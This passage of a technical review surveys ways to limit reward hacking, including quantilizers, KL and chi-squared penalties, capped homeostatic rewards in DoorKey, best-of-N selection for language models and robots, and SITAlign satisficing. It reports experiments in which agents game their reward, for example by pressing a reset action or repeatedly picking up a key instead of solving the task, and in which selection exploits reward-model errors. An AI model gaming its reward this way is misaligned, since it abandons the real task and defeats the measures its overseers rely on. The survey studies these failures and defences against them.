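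A quantilizer limits the increase in probability for every action, while the chi-squared penalty can allow a large increase for a rare one. If a q-quantilizer's actions fill the top fraction exactly, each becomes 1/q times as likely and the rest drop out, so χ² is 1/q − 1, which equals 1 for a 0.5-quantilizer. If an agent instead behaves like people in the four-action example, except that it takes D 3% of the time instead of 0.1%, its χ² is only about 0.84, although it takes D 30 times as often as people do.

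Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee assumes a positive correlation between the score and the true value. In the four-action example, the correlation is about −0.9 because D's harm outweighs everything else, so the guarantee doesn't apply. But designers whose tests missed D would measure a perfect correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood sugar control, in a small grid world, and in training a language model on human feedback. In each case, an agent that optimised the proxy without a penalty got less true reward than the base policy. The agent did better than the base policy when it was penalised for differing from it in the states it reached as well as in its actions. A penalty based only on differences in how the agent chose its actions was harder to get right, and in some environments the researchers struggled to find a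 penalty strength that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement. This fits Kosoy's analysis, which also compares how much time two policies spend in each state.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training the agent against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In five environments, their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained by the earlier method, as intended. Their average reward was also higher and steadier across a wide range of correlations. As with Kosoy's quantilal policy, the guarantee covers only states that the base policy sometimes visits.

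These results support staying close to a trusted policy, and they come from more realistic tasks than the grid or Mountain Car. They don't show whether sampling from the top of a base distribution would do as well, because the agents still maximise a penalised reward.

### A reward with a ceiling

Another way to limit the damage from a flawed reward is to cap how much of it an agent can collect. A homeostatic reward does this by modelling needs such as hunger. The agent is rewarded for relieving a need, but it can't relieve more need than it has. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a cap protects a task when the agent can also relieve its needs directly.

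The main task, DoorKey, takes place in a small grid, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays up to 1, and a little less the longer it takes. The agent also has three needs, for seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows slowly, and the matching event reduces it. The total drive is the sum of the squared needs,

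D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and at each step the agent gets a reward equal to the fall in D, which is negative if D rises.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the intermediate values cancel. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and the final drive can't be negative, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from these rewards. Discounting later rewards doesn't raise the limit.

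In half of the DoorKey comparison, Metoyer gave the agent a reset action that sets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start immediately earns the full 0.75, which is the most an agent can earn without reaching the goal. An agent that uses it once and then solves the task in 17 steps earns about another 0.98. On 200 sampled layouts of each task, the best solutions found with the reset action were worth at least 1.46 after discounting. A perfect maximiser would therefore use the action once or twice and still solve the task.

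The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy towards actions that led to more reward than expected. A training run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end. Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether the algorithm rescaled its learning signal within each batch of experience, a common step in PPO.

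| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. The pattern was the same in KeyCorridor, a similar task that ends with picking up a ball.

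Most of these agents acted almost at random instead of constantly choosing the reset action, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they chose it less often than a completely random agent would. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of episodes. They collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward for relieving needs, but less than half of the total that the best solutions earned.

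Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. A random agent with seven possible actions presses the reset action about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and should earn most of the 0.75 without any learning. After that, nearly all the frequent rewards depend on when the agent presses reset, and the rare reward for reaching the goal has little effect on learning by comparison. The training records fit this explanation, since nearly all the agents reached the goal by chance at some point but few began to learn the route before they failed. It is unclear how much the result depends on the learning algorithm. All the runs used the same setting for how strongly PPO encourages random choices, which could matter a good deal for agents that kept choosing almost at random.

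### Charging for the reset action

A modest price was enough to restore the task:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents typically pressed the reset action 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, much less than the 0.75 they could earn. With a penalty of 0.1, the same behaviour would lose 2.7, leaving the agent with a net loss. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed with this larger penalty. All the agents solved the task, though some still pressed the reset action.

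The penalty has to discourage the easy behaviour that the learner finds first. It doesn't need to remove all the benefit of tampering for a perfect maximiser, which already solves the task when the action carries no penalty. Designers can penalise only the actions they know about, so this remedy wouldn't work against an exploit they had missed.

The satisfaction reward helped when the agent couldn't tamper with it. With rescaling on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, and adding the satisfaction reward raised this to 20. When agents also had the reset action, which let them supply the satisfaction reward to themselves, they solved it in only 1 run, fewer than with the task reward alone.

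The ceiling itself helped somewhat. When Metoyer replaced the satisfaction reward with a fixed bonus for every event and no limit on the total, all 20 agents learned to collect the bonus repeatedly, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. None of the agents with the capped reward did this under the same training settings. With rescaling on, however, some agents with the capped reward kept picking up and dropping the key, even without a reset action. Nine of 20 did so when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did so at 1/30. At 1/20, the agents that did this ended with negative rewards from their needs because the other two needs stayed high.

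So a ceiling can remove a maximiser's reason to abandon a task, but a learner may not discover this. The earlier arguments about capped utility concern what a capable agent would choose once it understood its options. An agent that is still learning can settle on behaviour that scores lower by its own measure.

None of this tests satisficing as a choice rule. The reward had a ceiling, but PPO keeps adjusting the policy towards higher reward and has no threshold for a good enough amount. A satisficer could do better or worse, depending on its threshold. The failed agents earned about 0.7 in total, so a satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 could accept their behaviour. With a threshold of 1, the satisficer would have to keep searching, because only policies that sometimes reach the goal could pass.

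Other researchers have tested learners that do use thresholds, but mainly to see how well they reach a target. Shinriki and colleagues used bandits with correctly reported payoffs, as did the SatisfIA internship's work on aspiration-based Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) extends risk-sensitive satisficing to neural networks with an agent called RS². It tests the agent on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on a branching task whose rewards are either easy or hard to reach. The ability to find distant rewards is useful, but it could also lead a satisficer to a false reward that passes its threshold.

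## Choosing among a language model's answers

Carey's quantilizers had a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations to learn from. A language model can produce as many sample answers as its users will pay for, so its distribution of answers can serve as the base distribution. Best-of-N draws N answers to the same question from the model and returns the one with the highest proxy score, which usually comes from a reward model, a model of people's preferences.

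### Best-of-N as a rough quantilizer

Picking at random from the top 10 of 1,000 sampled answers approximates a 0.01-quantilizer. Picking the top 1 of 100, which is best-of-100 sampling, is a cruder approximation.

Best-of-N, like a 1/N-quantilizer, makes no answer more than N times as likely as the base model does. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's base probability. Its expected hidden harm is therefore at most N times the base model's.

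They differ in how they spread probability below that limit. Let an answer's rank *u* be the share of the base model's answers that score lower. The best of N draws ranks below *u* only if all N draws do, which has probability uᴺ. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N therefore makes an answer of rank *u* more likely by a factor of

N · uᴺ⁻¹

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this density in its analysis. For N = 100, the factor is 100 at the very top, 37 at rank 0.99 and 0.6 at rank 0.95. A 0.01-quantilizer has a factor of 100 everywhere above rank 0.99 and zero below it, whereas best-of-100 returns an answer from outside the top 1% 37% of the time.

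Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from the base model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the new policy's probability of giving answer *x*, and Q(x) is the base model's. To get the KL divergence, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, then average over the new policy's answers. Every answer from a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times likelier than under the base model, so its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.61. For best-of-N with no ties, it is log N − (N − 1)/N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the same expression as an upper bound for best-of-N in general.

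| Rule | Average rank | Largest increase for any answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 100 times | 3.62 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.995 | 100 times | 4.61 |
| 0.02-quantilizer | 0.990 | 50 times | 3.91 |

With the same limit on how much an answer's probability can increase, the quantilizer gets a higher average rank than best-of-N, and it can match best-of-100's average rank with half the limit. Best-of-N does better when measured by KL divergence, reaching an average rank of 0.990 with a divergence of 3.62, compared with 3.91 for the quantilizer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the highest reward any policy could get for its KL divergence, while two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

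Neither rule copes with D in the four-action example once N is large:

| N | Chance that best-of-N takes D | Average true value, best-of-N | Average true value, 1/N-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 1.0% | −2.73 | −2.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −88 | −93 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −629 | −1,000 |

### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting behaviour. But because KL divergence is an average of logarithms, it can stay small while a rare answer becomes much more common. Suppose the base model gives an answer once in a billion times and training raises that to once in a hundred. The answer is now ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15. A quantilizer with the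 same KL divergence makes no answer more than 1.16 times as likely.

The two methods also guard against different errors. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applies an earlier theorem showing that a KL penalty is the best defence against an adversary who can lower rewards within certain limits. If the penalty has strength β, the paper's formula implies that the adversary can lower the reward of an answer with base probability *p* by at most β × log(1/p). For D, that is 6.9 when β = 1. The adversary in the quantilizer's proof can give D a hidden cost of k/p, which is 1,100, the same as D's actual hidden cost. A KL penalty would need a strength of about 160 to allow for a loss that large, and the scores would then have little effect on the agent's choice.

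The weakness is worst when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail as one where the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If that chance is 1/x², errors above a million occur in one answer out of 10¹², and their average size is two million. A policy that gives such answers once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by 200 with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. It could get the same gain from errors above a billion with a divergence about 700 times smaller. If the policy could make no answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, errors above a million could add at most 0.0002 to the average score.

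Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score without giving better answers than the base model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the score's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

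Limiting how much an answer's probability can increase restricts the harm, but it can't make a score with heavy-tailed errors informative. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that samples from the base distribution and keeps only answers that score above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of a satisficer. This agent is also a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of base answers that pass. They assume that the score's errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the answers that pass eventually falls back to the base model's average, because nearly all of them pass through large errors.

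The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. They scored 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Random strings of text gave similar results, with one ambiguous case. A search for strings with abnormally high scores found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 and require a KL divergence of 13.35. This evidence is indirect because the tests measured scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they expect that some future rewards may have heavy tails.

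### More candidates, worse answers

Drawing more answers makes it likelier that a good one is among them, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make a large mistake. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the base model's answers. Since no answer becomes more than N times as likely, the average squared error on selected answers is at most N × ε², and the average error is at most

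√N · ε

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for N = 100. For N = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N loses nearly this much in some cases.

A simple example shows the typical pattern. Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank up to 0.95, but the top 5% of answers are exploits worth nothing. The average true value of best-of-N is then

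N/(N + 1) × 0.95ᴺ⁺¹

The average rises from 0.45 for a single draw to 0.62 for four draws, then falls to 0.52 for ten and 0.006 for a hundred. With 14 or more draws, the system would do better to return its first answer. The best quantilizer in this example has a *q* of about 0.31 and averages 0.69. Best-of-4 does worse than this quantilizer because it still returns some mediocre answers.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, which overstates the theorem, because only one of the four patterns is a rise followed by a fall. Wahi points out that a proxy can be wrong without causing any decline. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still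 ranks them correctly.

The decline occurs in practice, sometimes at small N. Ichihara and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a small reward model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the results are better evidence of how the decline happens than of how often it affects leading systems.

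### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks among them with probability proportional to

exp(λ × score)

At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, so the system samples from the base model. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For any λ, an answer can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times as likely as under the base model.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant called best-of-Poisson, which makes N random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many answers. No answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as before. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for its average score. Using the rule takes less computation than training a new model at every penalty strength, but it doesn't prevent reward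 hacking. If μ is too large, true reward falls, as it does under best-of-N.

Developers therefore still have to set N, λ or μ. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm chooses the value using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It finds the value at which a little more selection would neither raise nor lower the average true reward. The true scores can come from a better judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

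In one test, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy exactly right except at the top of the ranking, where higher proxy scores meant lower true rewards. When the top 5% was reversed, soft best-of-N with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and used small reward models trained on its preferences as proxies. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero.

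This method works when exploits are common enough to appear in the sample. If they are as rare as D, HedgeTune may miss them and recommend stronger selection.

### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, the same measure as in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, to limit how far selection can go. Their rule gives each answer a probability of

base probability × max(0, (score − c)/β)

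where β sets the strength of the penalty and *c* is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As with a quantilizer, answers below the cut-off drop out. Above it, an answer's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, whereas a quantilizer treats all those answers alike.

If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 11 times as likely. A KL penalty of the same strength could make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely, because it multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score.

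To apply the rule, the system draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate *c*. It then goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to (score − *c*)/β, and returns the first it accepts. β controls the strength of selection, whereas in best-of-N, N controls both that and the amount of computation. Drawing more answers only brings the system closer to the intended distribution, and its performance can't fall below a guaranteed level as N grows.

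Huang and colleagues tested this with up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, another small language model. The following results are for GSM8K and show the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
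| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The rule helped most with the worst reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours the rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. They expected this for questions with a single right answer, where their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if N is well chosen.

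Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method, called caution, instead lowers the scores of individual answers. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's score before applying best-of-N.

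They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions and tested it on three sets of problems, including the harder mathematics of MATH-500. The table shows the peak accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward and familiarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
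| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. This supports staying close to ordinary behaviour, but it also shows that the reward model was a poor guide on those problems. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format above a short, correct one that followed it, while caution favoured the correct one. Familiar answers can still be wrong, and the method would favour harmful answers in a task where those are the ordinary ones.

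The predictors that reproduced the reward model's features most closely gave somewhat lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted those of unfamiliar answers well and so failed to flag them.

Averaging several reward models is another way to reduce errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using a proxy grows as its errors grow or as the KL penalty weakens. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging *n* reward models shrinks the loss roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models would roughly halve it. But errors that all the models share would remain.

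### A robot that tries 75 movements

Best-of-N also applies to robots, where each candidate is a short series of movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They tested it on 60 simulated tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate without touching a person's hand. Before each choice, a verifier simulated every candidate for five time steps and scored its safety and progress.

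The researchers ran the verifier with correct physics and with three kinds of error. In one, its object positions were off by about 10 cm. In the other two, its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each task ten times in each setting.

| Verifier | Tasks completed safely, N = 1 | Tasks completed safely, N = 75 | Runs with a safety violation, N = 1 | Runs with a safety violation, N = 75 |
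|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| With errors (average of three) | 43.8% | 47.0% | 10.3% | 9.1% |

On average, more candidates still helped a little when the verifier was wrong, but most of the improvement in safety disappeared. Results got worse in some groups of tasks. When the arm in the simulation was over-responsive, safe completion in the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so they are illustrations, not typical cases.

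Filtering out movements that look dangerous wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers applied such a filter to decisions from 40 of the tasks, using the verifier with position errors. When the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe movements that it wrongly passed as safe and then selected rose from 95 to 161.

Soft selection with 75 candidates gave modest gains. The table shows the best setting for each kind of error:

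| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Each completion rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The best strength of selection also differed from one error to another, so designers who don't know how their verifier fails might not get even these gains. The researchers also tried adjusting the weights on safety and progress, which helped in the human-safety tasks but made results worse overall when the simulated arm was too weak. For position errors, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero.

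The robot makes a new choice every five steps, up to 40 times per run, so the limit of N applies to each choice and can compound over a whole task.

### Thresholds for every goal but one

None of these rules has a level at which an answer is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to language models with SITAlign, a method that maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, and requires the others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. The usual alternative adds all the scores with fixed weights, so a model may give up a lot of helpfulness to make an already harmless answer score slightly higher on harmlessness.

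The evidence for a threshold comes from a small experiment. The researchers generated 20 answers to each of a set of safety-related prompts and used a reward model to score them for harmlessness, on a scale from −36 to 0. They sorted the answers into six bands by score and asked GPT-4 whether each answer was harmless. GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. By that measure, pushing scores far above −12 has limited value, though up to one in ten of the answers that pass a threshold of −12 may still be harmful.

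SITAlign works while the model is writing, without retraining it. For each new token (a word or part of a word), it takes the following steps:

1. It takes the ten likeliest tokens.
2. It estimates how the finished answer would score on each objective after each token, using sample continuations.
3. It calculates a weight for each threshold. The weight is zero if the answer is already on course to meet the threshold, and larger if it is likely to fall short.
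4. It raises the probability of tokens with a high weighted total and draws the next token.

The third step approximates the weights, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its usual choices.

GPT-4 then compared SITAlign's answers with those of the unmodified model. The researchers set the harmlessness threshold so that SITAlign's answers won or tied half of these comparisons on harmlessness. On helpfulness, its rate of wins and ties was 22.3% better than that of a leading method that combines the scores using weights. When humour replaced harmlessness as the second goal, the advantage in helpfulness was about 10%. The weighted method did better on harmlessness and humour, as expected, since it keeps pushing them up. When the researchers raised SITAlign's thresholds, the scores on those goals soon levelled off while helpfulness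 kept falling.

The thresholds apply to expected scores, so they don't guarantee that each answer is acceptable. An expected score of −12 could come from equal chances of −4 and −20. GPT-4 also judged both the original threshold and the final results, so any harm it tends to overlook would be missing from both.

More importantly, SITAlign still maximises its main objective, helpfulness. A threshold on harmlessness stops the system from over-optimising harmlessness, but only the KL penalty limits how far it can exploit errors in the helpfulness score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation. A full satisficer would set a threshold for helpfulness too. If it drew answers from the base model until one passed every threshold, it would also be a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of the base model's answers that pass. If one answer in five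 passed, no answer would become more than five times as likely as it was under the base model.
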